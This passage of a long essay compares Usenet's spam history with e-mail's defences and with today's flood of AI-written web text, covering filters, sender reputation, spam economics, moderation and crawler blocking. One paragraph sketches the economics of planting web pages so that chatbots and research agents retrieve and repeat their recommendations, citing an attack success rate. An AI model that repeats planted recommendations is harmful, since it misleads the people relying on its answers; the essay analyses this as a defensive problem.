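A strike by the makers of open datasets would therefore run into the same problem as the strike of 1998. The largest companies have their own filters and crawlers and would barely notice, while universities and small companies, which rely on the open versions, would lose the most. The better-funded users would pay for the shared work only if they wanted to or if someone made payment a condition of access.

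### Who has leverage over publishers today

A Usenet death penalty worked because the provider's customers wanted space on servers that other administrators controlled. Leaving a site out of a training set puts no comparable pressure on its owner, who usually can't tell and loses nothing. Influencing the people who mass-produce pages requires control over what they want, which is usually visitors, advertising money or mentions in chatbots' answers.

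In March 2024 Google introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. Like Usenet's definition of spam, the rule applies whether a person or a program wrote the text. But Google must also judge the publisher's purpose and whether the pages help anyone, which the Breidbart Index never required. Google can reduce the number of visitors to a site that breaks the rule by lowering its ranking or removing it from the results.

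Some evidence suggests that this worked within search. Google said in April 2024 that its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 45%, but it did not publish the data behind the figure. Ian Nuttall, who runs websites, tracked about 49,000 sites and found that 837 of them (1.7%) vanished from Google's index soon after the rule appeared. In 2025 Graphite found that AI-written articles made up about half of all new articles but only 14% of those that ranked in Google. Google may have demoted the others, but new articles on little-known sites would often rank badly even without a rule.

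The rule has not stopped people from publishing such pages. The AI-generated share of the web has kept growing since, partly on the sites of small businesses and clubs that may care little about search rankings. Pages that Google removes from its results stay online, where other crawlers can collect them.

Google has also faced the old complaint that penalties hurt innocent customers. In 2024 it began penalising sites that exploit their good ranking by hosting other companies' pages. Publishers objected that this hurt legitimate business, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was demoting news publishers unfairly. UUNET's customers could move to another provider, but publishers have no other search engine of similar size to turn to. Google also makes its decisions in private, whereas anyone could argue against a Usenet Death Penalty in a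 newsgroup.

Advertising networks control much of the money. In 2023 NewsGuard found advertisements from 141 major brands on unreliable, largely AI-written news sites, and Google's advertising service had placed over 90% of them. That June the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade group, estimated that 15% of the money its members spent on automated advertising went to "made for advertising" sites, which exist mainly to show ads. In its next benchmark, published in 2024, the share was about 6%. Different companies took part in the two studies, and many of these sites contain no AI text, but a drop of that size suggests buyers can cut off money quickly when they pay attention. As with the Usenet death penalty, publishers may have moved to less careful buyers.

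This pressure works only on publishers who depend on advertising revenue. The Pravda network and the companies that spammed r/biohackers need to appear in chatbots' answers instead, so the operators of chatbots and search engines have the most leverage over them. Reddit's removal of Otterly.AI's communities, which also ended their citations, is the closest example in today's evidence to the Usenet Death Penalty, and it required a decision by only one company.

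Web hosts and domain registrars are the nearest equivalent to UUNET, since they have a contract with each publisher and can close its account, but they have little duty to do so. Since April 2024 ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, has required registrars to act against malware, phishing and similar attacks, and against spam only when it is used to deliver them. These rules don't cover content farms. Some platforms have set their own limits. In September 2023 Amazon began limiting authors to self-publishing three new e-books a day, but it has not shown how much this reduced mass-produced books. Such a limit slows down a single account, much as the Breidbart Index did, but a spammer can get around it by opening more accounts.

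Companies that provide AI models could act even earlier, when the text is written. OpenAI, for example, reported in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that year. It closes accounts, as Netcom could have done, but it faces the same difficulty because banned customers can switch to another company or run a free model on their own computers.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act goes further and requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it, as far as this is technically possible. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December. It is too early to tell whether it has changed the share of AI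 text on the web that filters can recognise.

The law will be of limited use for cleaning crawls. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user wrote, so much AI-edited text will carry no mark. Anyone who wants to hide a text's origin can also remove metadata by copying the words, or weaken a watermark by rewording them. Similar laws elsewhere may help less with text. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. China has required labels on AI-generated text since September 2025, including hidden labels in a file's metadata, but a crawler that keeps only the words loses the hidden ones.

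## Why e-mail survived the same spam

E-mail is a good comparison for Usenet because both systems passed text between independent servers, had no central owner, and were flooded by spammers. In 1998 Sunil Paul, the head of a company that sold spam filters, warned a conference of internet providers that e-mail "could end up unusable, the way many people consider newsgroups unusable", according to Internet News' *Spam Solution Modeled on Success of Anti-Virus Software*.

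Paul was right about the amount of spam. *Record Broken* (Gaudin, 2004) cites counts by the security company MessageLabs, which found that spam grew from half of the world's e-mail in mid-2003 to 67.6% in April 2004. In the United States it reached 82%. The world figure is close to Usenet's in August 1997, when two in three articles were spam, excluding cancel messages. MessageLabs sold spam protection, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but it reported no fall in e-mail use.

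The averages hid large differences between mailboxes. Hayes (2003), in *Spam, Spam, Spam, Lovely Spam*, found that 1,571 of the 6,028 messages that arrived in five months (26%) were spam. Yet when the Pew Internet Project asked 2,500 internet users about their e-mail at work, half said they got no spam there.

### Who owns a mailbox and who owns a newsgroup

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann thinks ownership explains why e-mail fared better. In *The Internet is a semicommons* (2010), he uses the property theorist Henry Smith's term "semicommons" for a resource that is private for one use and shared for another, like fields that villagers farmed separately but grazed in common. Usenet's newsgroups were shared but ran on private servers.

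Nobody owned a whole newsgroup, because each newsgroup was stored on thousands of servers and each server held parts of thousands of newsgroups. An administrator who deleted a spam article removed it from only one server, and the group's readers had no control over any server. This arrangement also protected speech, because an article that one site censored still arrived from another. John Gilmore's remark that the net "treats censorship as damage and routes around it" was originally about Usenet.

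An e-mail server handles mail only for its own users. Its owner can install a filter without asking anyone's permission, and if the filter makes mistakes, only those users lose messages. Users who dislike the results can move to a provider with a better filter, so providers compete on filtering. Grimmelmann calls these boundaries between servers "defensible borders". The drawback is that e-mail isn't public, so a good message reaches only the people its author thought to include.

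The argument overstates how helpless Usenet's administrators were. The University of Toronto's server also filtered incoming messages, and it rejected a great deal of spam. But its filter could not protect the newsgroups themselves. If the people who answered questions in a group read it through unfiltered servers and gave up, Toronto's readers lost those answers too. E-mail users depend much less on other people's filters, because someone with a good filter still gets messages from their bank or their sister. A mail filter can also treat each user differently, which matters because one person may have asked for a newsletter that another considers junk.

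### Other explanations for e-mail's survival

Money is one rival explanation, since companies needed e-mail and paid to keep it working. Gaudin cites an estimate that businesses held 40% of the world's 980 million active accounts in 2004, and the anti-spam industry was soon worth billions of dollars. Nobody spent comparable sums on Usenet, which lost money for many providers that carried it. But ownership helps explain the spending. A company that bought a mail filter got the whole benefit in its own mailboxes, and no buyer could do the same for a newsgroup.

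Central control fits the timing less well. A few big companies now filter much of the world's mail, but Gmail opened only in April 2004, the month of MessageLabs' record. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) found that Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail together accounted for about 16.5% of the addresses on the lists of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. A spammer's list isn't a full count of e-mail users, but it suggests that people kept using e-mail before most of it moved to a few operators.

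A stronger rival explanation is that e-mail had no substitute. Newsgroup readers could move to a web forum on the same subject and lose little. In 2004 no service other than e-mail let people write to almost anyone they had to deal with, including employers, shops and officials. Web forums provide a rough test, because each had an owner who could delete spam and ban spammers. They were well defended, by Grimmelmann's standard, but text on the Italian forums that Rinaldi and colleagues collected peaked in 2008, so having an owner did not keep people there.

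Boundaries best explain why e-mail's defences worked, and the lack of a substitute for e-mail best explains why people put up with spam until then. With only two systems to compare, nobody can say how much each contributed.

### The defences that worked

Blocklists were the first defense. In the late 1990s the network engineer Paul Vixie began publishing the Realtime Blackhole List, which listed the network addresses that spam came from. Mail servers that subscribed refused all mail from those addresses. This worked like a passive Usenet Death Penalty and drew the same complaint, since it also blocked the innocent customers of a listed provider, and several companies sued.

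Spammers then began sending through other people's computers, which they had infected with malware. MessageLabs estimated in 2004 that 70% of spam travelled through such machines. The blocklists adapted quickly. Kanich and colleagues found that one large list included 81% of 40,864 computers hijacked by the Storm botnet. Of those, 77% were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and the list typically added the others within an hour and a half. One entry could block everything a machine sent afterwards, which no cancel message could do.

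Filters that read the text deal with machines that no list has caught. Matching exact copies failed on e-mail for the same reason as on Usenet. Paul's company, by then called Brightmail, collected spam at thousands of decoy addresses and found that 90% of the messages were unique, Hayes reported. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised a statistical method instead:

1. The filter counts how often each word appears in the user's spam and in the user's wanted mail.
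2. From these counts it estimates, for each word, the probability p that a message containing the word is spam.
3. For a new message, it picks the words whose p is closest to 0 or 1 and combines them as p₁p₂…pₙ / (p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)).

If a message has three telling words with spam probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the numerator is 0.144 and the denominator is 0.144 + 0.016, so the result is 0.9. The formula treats words as independent, which they aren't, but in Graham's tests it missed only about five spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no wanted mail. Spammers had not yet tried to beat it.

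A filter like this needs a mailbox to learn from. To get past it, a spammer has to write like the recipient's usual correspondents, who are different for every recipient. Users supply the examples by marking messages as spam. By 2003 more than 300,000 people were pooling these judgements through a service called SpamNet. Their complaints took as little effort as those Kollock and Smith had seen in newsgroups, but each one now improved a filter.

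Sender authentication dealt with forgery, which e-mail allowed as freely as Usenet did. It relies mainly on three standards. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the receiving server checks the signature against a key that the domain publishes. With DMARC, the domain's owner tells receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks. The problem of matching keys to users had stopped Usenet's designers. DKIM avoids it by giving keys to domains, which already have a public directory.

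A valid signature gives the receiving operator a reliable name to keep a record under, but it doesn't make a message welcome, since spammers can register domains and sign their mail too. A sender reputation is a running score for a domain or machine, based on signs such as how many recipients report its messages, how many messages go to decoy or dead addresses, and how suddenly its volume grows. The operator delivers mail from senders with good scores, diverts or refuses mail from those with bad ones, and accepts only small amounts from newcomers. Under the Breidbart Index, a poster with no recent record could start with a full allowance. Since February 2024, Google has required senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to use all three standards and keep reported spam below 0.3%.

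### Why a few companies now run most mailboxes

All of these defences work better at scale. An operator with millions of users sees a campaign arrive in many mailboxes at once and has more reports to learn from. Kanich and colleagues also made Storm send its pharmacy advertisements to test accounts. Gmail let about one in 15,000 into the inbox, Yahoo let in one in 58,000, and Hotmail let in none. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, on slightly looser settings than usual, let through one in 760. The team warned against ranking the services on a single campaign, but also found many small domains that seemed to have no effective filtering.

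Rao and Reiley, two economists who studied the costs of spam, concluded that these economies of scale helped to concentrate e-mail among a few providers. Those providers' users get good filtering at no extra charge. Someone who runs a small mail server, however, sends too little mail to build a strong reputation and has to satisfy rules that the largest operators set.

The rules are also hard to inspect, so a small business whose invoices land in spam folders may never learn why. Ferrara (2019), in *The History of Digital Spam*, suspects that much of the best work on spam detection is secret. Companies want to keep an advantage over competitors, spammers could exploit published details, and filters are already so accurate that further research may not be worthwhile.

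### When spam pays

A spam message is worth sending when:

share that passes the filter × response rate × profit per response > cost of sending

Kanich and colleagues measured most of these terms by joining Storm in 2008. They ran eight infected machines that Storm used as relays between its command servers and the computers that sent the spam. As instructions passed through, the team replaced the links to an online pharmacy with links to a harmless copy of the site. The copy took no money or personal details, so the team counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale.

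Over 26 days Storm's machines tried to send 347,590,389 of the altered messages. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them (23.8%), 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 reached the purchase page. Their baskets came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Pharmacies typically paid spammers 40% to 50% of each sale, so the profit per response was at most about $49. The sum is then:

0.238 × 0.00000034 × $49 = $0.000004 per message, or $4 per million

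The response rate here is the 28 sales divided by the 82.7 million messages that servers accepted. It therefore includes the effect of any filtering after that point, which the team could not measure across all providers. With only 28 sales, chance alone could have put the number anywhere from about 19 to 40, but that would not change the comparison with these costs:

| Way of sending | Cost per million messages | Cost compared with Storm's $4 |
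|---|---|---|
| Spam service, 2008 | Just under $80 | 20 times |
| Spam service advertised to Hayes, 2003 | $99 | 25 times |
| Legitimate bulk e-mail, 2008 | Roughly $800 | 200 times |
| E-mail with a one-cent fee | $10,000 | 2,500 times |
| Advertising by post | $250,000 to $1 million | At least 62,500 times |

Anyone who hired a spam service to send these advertisements would have lost money. Storm kept sending them, probably because its operators were advertising for themselves and paid almost nothing for each extra message. The team estimated that it had observed about 1.5% of the network, which would put total pharmacy sales at around $3.5 million a year. The operators' share would be more than enough to pay a few programmers.

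Filters alone can't stop a sender who pays nothing per message. If a better filter halves the share that gets through, the sender can send twice as many. Reputation helps because a blocked sender has to pay for a new identity. If a spammer buys a domain for $10 and mail operators block it after 100,000 messages, domains add $100 to the cost of sending a million messages, 25 times what Storm earned from that many.

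Response rates also vary widely. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2003 that one American spammer had made 3,600 sales of an herbal stimulant from ten million messages, more than 4,000 times Storm's rate. Kanich and colleagues therefore warned against applying their rate to other campaigns.

### Why senders never had to pay

In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. A small charge on sending therefore looked like an obvious remedy. Hayes pointed out that ordinary users would hardly notice a charge of one cent a message, but someone who sent 100 million messages would owe $1 million. The computer scientist Scott Fahlman suggested that senders pay the recipient, who could return the money if the message was welcome.

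A one-cent fee per message would have ruined Storm's pharmacy business, but it might not have stopped the man selling the herbal stimulant, who earned about 1.8 cents per message if he also made $49 a sale. Someone would also have had to collect the fee across borders, and when a hijacked computer sent the spam, its owner would have received the bill. The biggest obstacle was getting started, because anyone who refused unpaid mail would lose messages from everyone who hadn't joined the scheme.

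Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed in 1992 requiring computing time from senders instead of money. In Hashcash, a well-known version, the sender's computer tries numbers until one, combined with the recipient's address and the date, gives a hash that starts with a set number of zero bits. For 20 zero bits, this takes about a million tries on average. The recipient can check the answer with a single calculation.

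Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. They considered limits of 1,750 and 250 messages per machine per day, which mean puzzles of about 49 seconds and almost six minutes. They then compared these limits with real sending patterns. Most senders were well within both, as 93.5% of machines sent fewer than 75 messages a day. But people send mail in bursts, while a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night. Spread evenly over the day, the looser limit allows only 73 messages an hour, which 1% of machines exceeded. The stricter one allows about 11, which 13% exceeded.

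Some of the heavy senders were mailing lists, which the scheme could exempt. Hijacked machines were a worse problem. A spammer with 50,000 of them could still send 87.5 million messages a day under the looser limit, using electricity that other people paid for. In a later mailing-list discussion, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton restated the result that a puzzle easy enough for honest senders is too easy to keep spammers out.

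Two proposals tried to make proof-of-work practical by combining it with spam filters. Adam Back, who invented Hashcash, used it to let messages past filters that might wrongly block them, without requiring it from everyone. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggested requiring a puzzle only for messages that a filter already suspected. Both would spare most honest senders, but both need a filter that already works fairly well, so the puzzle plays only a minor role.

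### The same sum for AI text

The break-even formula also works for a web page written by a language model, but with different values. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. If the cost of writing a page falls at the same rate, a search company that relies on filtering alone would have to cut the share of these pages that gets through about 13-fold every year to keep them unprofitable.

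That can't go on for long, because publishers also need domains, hosting and accounts, whose prices aren't falling nearly as fast. As writing becomes almost free, they will make up most of the cost of publishing, and operators can raise those costs by tracking reputation. If a $10 domain can get only 1,000 pages into an index before the operator stops trusting it, each page costs an extra cent, no matter how cheaply a model writes it.

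A planted page can also earn much more than a spam e-mail because, like a Usenet post, it can reach many readers. Suppose a chatbot retrieves the page for 1,000 questions and repeats its recommendation 40% of the time, about the rate in the Cornell Tech attack on research agents when they retrieved one altered page. If one in 1,000 people who read the recommendation buys the product, at a profit of $49, the page earns about $20. At a cost of one cent per page, the spammer roughly breaks even if only one page in 2,000 does this well. The purchase rate and the number of questions are guesses, but the example shows that a filter may have to stop nearly every planted page to make the spam unprofitable when one page can reach many people.

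None of those people needs to visit the page, so its publisher doesn't need a convincing website. Some publishers don't need sales either. A state that pays for propaganda doesn't have to break even, so raising the cost per page reduces how much it can publish on its budget but doesn't make it stop.

Defenders of AI data are in a position more like e-mail's than Usenet's. A search index or training set has an owner who decides what goes into it, can change the filter without anyone's agreement, and benefits from better filtering. The owner can also track every domain's reputation, as search engines and Common Crawl already do in their own ways. Spammers can still get around reputation checks by posting comments on a trusted site, much as the Storm botnet sent mail through computers with clean records.

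Mail operators receive spam reports from recipients, an advantage that the owner of an index lacks. Chatbot users can at best report a bad answer, not the page behind it. The owner could pay people to read samples of the retrieved pages, or add a report button next to each cited source. Either would favour companies with many users or large budgets, as spam reports did in e-mail. A small developer would probably have to rely on a large company's index.

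## Moderated groups and closed communities

Ordinary newsgroups had no owner, but in a moderated one, a person or small team decided what appeared, much as the owner of a web forum does. Thousands of independent servers then carried the approved posts. McKeon (1997), in *Moderated Newsgroups FAQ*, counted over 280 moderated groups in the eight main hierarchies and about 80 in alt.*, and compared the moderator to the editor of a scientific journal and to a restaurant's "polite but determined doorman".

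### How moderation worked

Servers e-mailed unapproved articles to the moderator instead of publishing them. According to the Big-8 Management Board's *Moderated Newsgroups*, the e-mail went to a relay, which looked up the moderator's address and forwarded the article. The moderator, or the moderator's software, then either rejected the article or added an "Approved" header and posted it. Some moderators also trimmed articles or added comments.

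Servers checked only that an article had an Approved line, so people could approve their own articles. In 1993 a user of alt.hackers called moderation "trivial to overcome". Spinellis (1993), in *Why does moderation generally work so well?*, replied with an article whose Approved line consisted of "Yes" and Spinellis's address. Robert (1999), in *I've not understood moderator's work*, confirmed the loophole to a surprised administrator and explained that the design came from "a time when people on USENET were nice". Most servers eventually let only selected users add the line, but a forger needed only one server that still let anyone add it.

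Some moderators closed the gap with a program called PGPMoose. It added a digital signature to each article the moderator approved, while a second program watched the group and sent a cancel message for anything without a valid signature. Usenet generally accepted these cancels, according to McKeon, but they had no effect on servers that ignored cancels.

Moderating a group took several hours a week, so many moderators automated part of the work. A typical program kept a list of known posters and approved their articles at once. It held articles from new addresses for the moderator, who added an address to the list if its first article was acceptable. The moderator's work then grew with the number of newcomers instead of the number of articles. However, a spammer could get past this check by forging an address on the list.

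*Making Moderation Easy*, a guide to a moderation program called STUMP that about 23 newsgroups used, recommended teams over lone moderators. It noted that moderators were unpaid and "get sick, fall in love, work overtime, have kids".

### Whether moderated groups lasted longer

Allbery (2008), who moderated several groups and favoured moderation, warned in *Pitfalls of Newsgroup Moderation* that a moderated group died as soon as nobody was moderating it, however many people wanted to post, whereas an open group could survive on a few devoted posters until interest returned. Groups with only one moderator were especially likely to die.

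In November 2006, 131 moderated groups in Usenet's main hierarchies had been inactive for at least two years, and 10 to 20 more became inactive each year, according to the Big-8 Management Board's *Moderator Vacancy Investigations*. Even if the number of moderated groups had grown from 280 in 1997 to 390, about a third of them were inactive.

Open groups died too, and in 2011 the Big-8 Management Board proposed removing 198 unmoderated groups that had no on-topic threads of their own, a plan qartl (2011) scorned in *More junta flouncing*. The Board's *The Great Downsizing 2011/2* (2011) proposed removing another 23 groups, all moderated, that had had no on-topic traffic for years. Most newsgroups were unmoderated, so these totals don't show which kind died faster. But two of the 23, a group about Telugu culture and one for people who had lost a pregnancy, also appear in the Big-8 Management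 Board's *Changing the Moderation Status of Existing Groups*, a list of open groups that had switched to moderation. The pregnancy group switched because of trolls, and moderation may have kept them out, but the group still lost its on-topic traffic.

Few open groups could switch to moderation, because some servers would have kept treating them as open and users would have seen different versions of the same group. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, could switch more easily because it ran its own newsgroups. In March 2008, after two weeks of daily spam through Google Groups, it began making several of them moderated, according to Mozilla's *Bug 425122* (2008).

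The remaining moderated groups were sometimes neglected for years. Scott Hazen Mueller shut down the system that handled moderation for several groups in July 2018. The Big-8 Management Board was dormant at the time and resumed work only in 2020, according to its *New Usenet management committee sees bright future for Internet's oldest discussion network* (2020). In February 2024 its members were still planning to ask Mueller about replacements, according to the Board's minutes (Big-8 Management Board, 2024). The Board was quicker to help a group on the Second World War, announcing a new moderator five months after it began looking into the group's silence in September 2023.

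An open group could also stay busy but lose its purpose. In 2010 a user complained that soc.religion.quaker looked active but had no Quakers posting in it, and that most of the articles were off topic. Counting articles would have made the group seem to have survived. Bonine (2010) replied that every other group in soc.religion.* was moderated, except the one for satanism.

Some moderated groups and some open ones lasted. Levine (2021) reports in *distributed network control* that he was still moderating comp.compilers, which he started in the 1980s, and that he also found interesting discussion in the unmoderated groups comp.arch and uk.railway. There is therefore no good evidence that moderated groups outlasted open ones.

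Newer research suggests that moderation improves what people read. *Post Approvals in Online Communities (2022)* studied more than 200,000 Facebook groups, some of which had begun to require approval before a post was published. After the change, members of those groups posted less, but they commented more on the posts that appeared and reported fewer of them. The people running the groups did not spend more time on them on average, though the groups tended to appoint more leaders, which matches Allbery's advice to build a team.

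### Kill files and scoring

In a group without a moderator, readers could filter for themselves. Kill files, which first appeared in Larry Wall's newsreader rn, could hide articles by author or by words in the subject line. Some newsreaders, including Gnus, offered a more flexible method called scoring, in which the reader gave points to features of an article and hid anything below a chosen total. For example, a reader might subtract 100 points for "$$$" in the subject and 50 for crossposting to more than five groups, add 200 for a favourite author, and hide everything below -80. A stranger's article with "$$$" in the subject would score -100 and be hidden, while a widely crossposted article by the favourite author would score 150 and stay visible.

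This kind of filtering changed only what one person saw. Servers still stored the spam, newcomers still saw it, and every reader had to filter it separately. A reader who no longer saw spam also had less reason to complain to the spammer's provider. Peter da Silva, replying to Allbery (1999) in *A Different Kind of Enlightenment*, criticised people whose answer to abuse was "get a better killfile". He argued that this would leave the net usable only by geeks and drive away everybody else who had something to contribute.

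The web has similar tools. In November 2025 the artist Tega Brain released Slop Evader, a browser extension that limits searches to material published before ChatGPT's release, according to 404 Media's *AI Slop*. Its users get cleaner results but miss everything people have written since.

### Usenet II

Da Silva and Allbery were writing in Usenet II, an attempt to close off a whole network instead of a single group. It is usually dated to 1998, although Lange's *Group Proposes Usenet2* described administrators offering it in October 1997. Its newsgroup names began with net., like those of Usenet's early groups, and its servers exchanged articles only with "sound" sites, whose administrators made their users follow the rules. Posters had to give a real e-mail address and could not start a discussion in more than three newsgroups or post binaries. Software cancelled any article crossposted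 to ordinary Usenet. A steering committee appointed "czars" to run parts of the hierarchy.

This gave the network the clear boundary that Kollock and Smith had found missing from Usenet. It also made administrators answer for the users at their sites from the start, whereas the Usenet Death Penalty did so only after months of complaints. Early backers included the New York provider Panix, the archive Deja News, and Stanford and Penn State universities. Victoria Fike of Panix told Lange that many longtime users had given up on Usenet because "the garbage ratio was so high". Hoyt Hudson of InterAccess, a Chicago provider, asked who would judge whether people were following the rules and said it sounded like "a Big Brother scenario".

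Usenet II faded away, and its website had gone offline by 2011. The usual explanation, which is poorly documented, is that filters on ordinary Usenet improved and spammers moved to e-mail, so there was less need for a refuge. The small number of participants probably mattered too. The 1999 discussion was thoughtful and free of spam, but only five people took part, and it began with Allbery recommending an article on a website. One discussion isn't enough to judge a network's traffic, but people with questions had good reason to ask them where more people would see them, and to join Usenet II they first had to persuade their administrator to request the feed.

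### Volunteer moderators on Reddit

Moderated communities now seem to contain less AI text than open ones. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that about 5% of the text on Reddit and Wikipedia is AI-generated, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and partly credits volunteer moderators.

The figures are not directly comparable, since they come from different detectors and different kinds of writing. Gilbert's source for Wikipedia is a review of a 2024 study by Creston Brooks and colleagues at Princeton. They found AI text in about 5% of the English articles created in August 2024, a figure that doesn't cover the millions of older ones. LinkedIn members often write to promote themselves, and the site has offered them AI writing tools, so its share would probably be higher even with volunteer moderators. LinkedIn has left the reporting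 to its readers, and in July 2026 it gave them a "Seems Like AI Slop" button.

Gilbert, a researcher, also moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history. Reddit promotes posts that collect votes early, which favours quick answers over good ones. The moderators remove short replies, jokes and bare links so that answers that take longer to write can still be seen. They also remove AI text, because a chatbot can post a long answer before a historian has had time to research one.

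Moderators used to judge only whether a writer knew the subject, and now they also have to judge whether the writer is a person. Members increasingly accuse one another of using AI. The accused are often real experts, including one famous historian. People learning English and people with disabilities are accused more often than others. The moderators delete public accusations but sometimes mistake human writing for AI too. They offer appeals, but Gilbert has seen wrongly accused people leave.

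Moderators also miss some AI text. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a debating community, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months. The moderators learned about the experiment from the researchers.

Requiring newcomers to apply for membership is no longer a reliable defence either. Kyle Kingsbury runs a server on Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers. In a July 2025 post quoted by Willison, he described what looked like a marketing campaign that used a language model to write a plausible application for an account and then posted links to market reports. A person has to read each application, and every wrong refusal deprives somebody of "their connection to a niche community". Usenet moderators could usually judge from a newcomer's first article whether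 to trust them, but a language model can now write a good first article for almost nothing.

### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

English Wikipedia has tightened its rules on AI in three steps:

- In August 2025 its editors let administrators delete a page without the usual week of discussion if the author had clearly not checked an AI's output. Signs include invented references and text in which a chatbot addresses its user.
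- In November 2025 a new guideline told editors not to use language models to write new articles from scratch.
- In March 2026 the editors voted overwhelmingly to prohibit using them to write or rewrite any article text. The exceptions are light copyediting of an editor's own writing and translation, and in both cases a person must check the result.

Under the 2026 rule, a suspicious style is not enough to punish an editor, because some people write like chatbots. Wikipedia also has an advantage over AskHistorians, since readers can check an article's sources no matter who wrote it. Other language editions of Wikipedia set their own rules.

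Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT's answers on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot appeared. The site's volunteer moderators found that people could produce the answers in seconds and that many were wrong but looked right. In May 2023 the company that owns the site told moderators that, in most cases, they should stop removing posts merely because they suspected AI had written them. It argued that moderators were suspending innocent people. Many moderators went on strike that June and returned in August after negotiating new rules. Unlike Usenet's cancellers in 1998, they were striking against a single owner, which had to negotiate with them.

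Moderators could keep AI answers off Stack Overflow, but they could not stop programmers from taking their questions to a chatbot. Users posted over 200,000 questions a month in early 2014 and about 3,900 in December 2025, a fall of 98%. The decline began before ChatGPT, and some users blame the site's habit of closing beginners' questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful. They estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months.

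### Open-source projects and preprint servers

Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, receive AI-written bug reports and proposed changes from strangers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports were AI junk and only about 5% described real flaws. The project had paid rewards for security reports since 2019 and stopped in January 2026. By that spring Stenberg was receiving less junk but many more good reports, also written with AI, and was spending hours a day on them. So even when AI text is accurate, a small team may not have time to read it.

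Some projects have returned to lists of known contributors. In January 2026 tldraw, which makes drawing software, began automatically closing code changes from outsiders. The next month Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the Ghostty terminal program, released Vouch, which requires an existing contributor to vouch for a newcomer before a project accepts the newcomer's changes. Projects can also use one another's lists. Vouch goes further than Usenet's lists of known posters, because newcomers need someone to vouch for them before they submit anything.

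Preprint servers, where scientists share papers before peer review, have taken similar steps. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because its volunteers were receiving hundreds a month. In January 2026 it stopped letting new authors qualify to submit with only a university e-mail address. They now generally need a personal endorsement or an earlier paper on the server.

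Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) examined about two million preprints, and their findings help explain the pressure. Scientists posted about a third more papers on arXiv after they started using language models, and over 50% more on servers for biology and social science. Among papers written with AI, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published, while the opposite was true of other papers. Moderators can no longer take polished writing as a sign of careful work.

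### How much text has left the shared web

These restrictions govern who may write. Many sites also restrict who may copy. A sign-up wall or a blocked crawler protects a community's servers and gives it something to sell, but it also keeps new text out of Common Crawl. Recent figures show how far this has gone:

- In December 2025 The Register reported that 5.6 million websites were telling OpenAI's training crawler to stay away, up from 3.3 million in July.
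- BuzzStream, a marketing software company, checked 100 leading British and American news sites around the end of 2025. It found that 79% blocked at least one crawler that collects training data and 75% blocked Common Crawl's.
- Reddit has used its robots.txt file since mid-2024 to tell crawlers to stay away unless their owners have an agreement with it. In August 2025 it also began limiting the Internet Archive to its home page.
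- Stack Overflow used to publish its questions and answers as a free download on the Internet Archive. Since July 2024 users have had to log in for the files and agree not to train a language model on them.

Counting sites can mislead, because one large forum holds more text than thousands of small sites. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) measured the text itself in C4, an older open dataset drawn from Common Crawl. By April 2024, site owners had fully closed off about 5% of all C4's text, but 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Blocking has spread since then, but Common Crawl's page totals can't show how much, because when one site blocks the crawler, it can collect more pages from others. The crawl probably stays about the same size but contains less news and conversation.

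Blocking a crawler affects only future copies, since Common Crawl keeps its old files. The decline in questions on Stack Overflow is a more lasting loss. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, only the chatbot's company has a record of the exchange, so there is no public page for others to crawl.

Open text can also end up in one company's hands. People who posted to Usenet in its early years sent their articles to every server that accepted a copy. But in the May 2026 mailing-list discussion in which Inbar took part, Kevin Bowling could think of no better way to get those articles than to scrape them page by page from Google's archive.

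### Who gets paid

Some communities sell access to their text. In early 2024 Reddit reportedly agreed to license its posts to an AI company for $60 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *Reddit's set to rake in $60m per year*. The buyer was Google, and Reddit signed a deal with OpenAI that May. Pinar Yildirim, a marketing professor quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Who benefits in the deal between Reddit and OpenAI*, thought the OpenAI deal would give Reddit a new source of income and give OpenAI better data than its rivals had.

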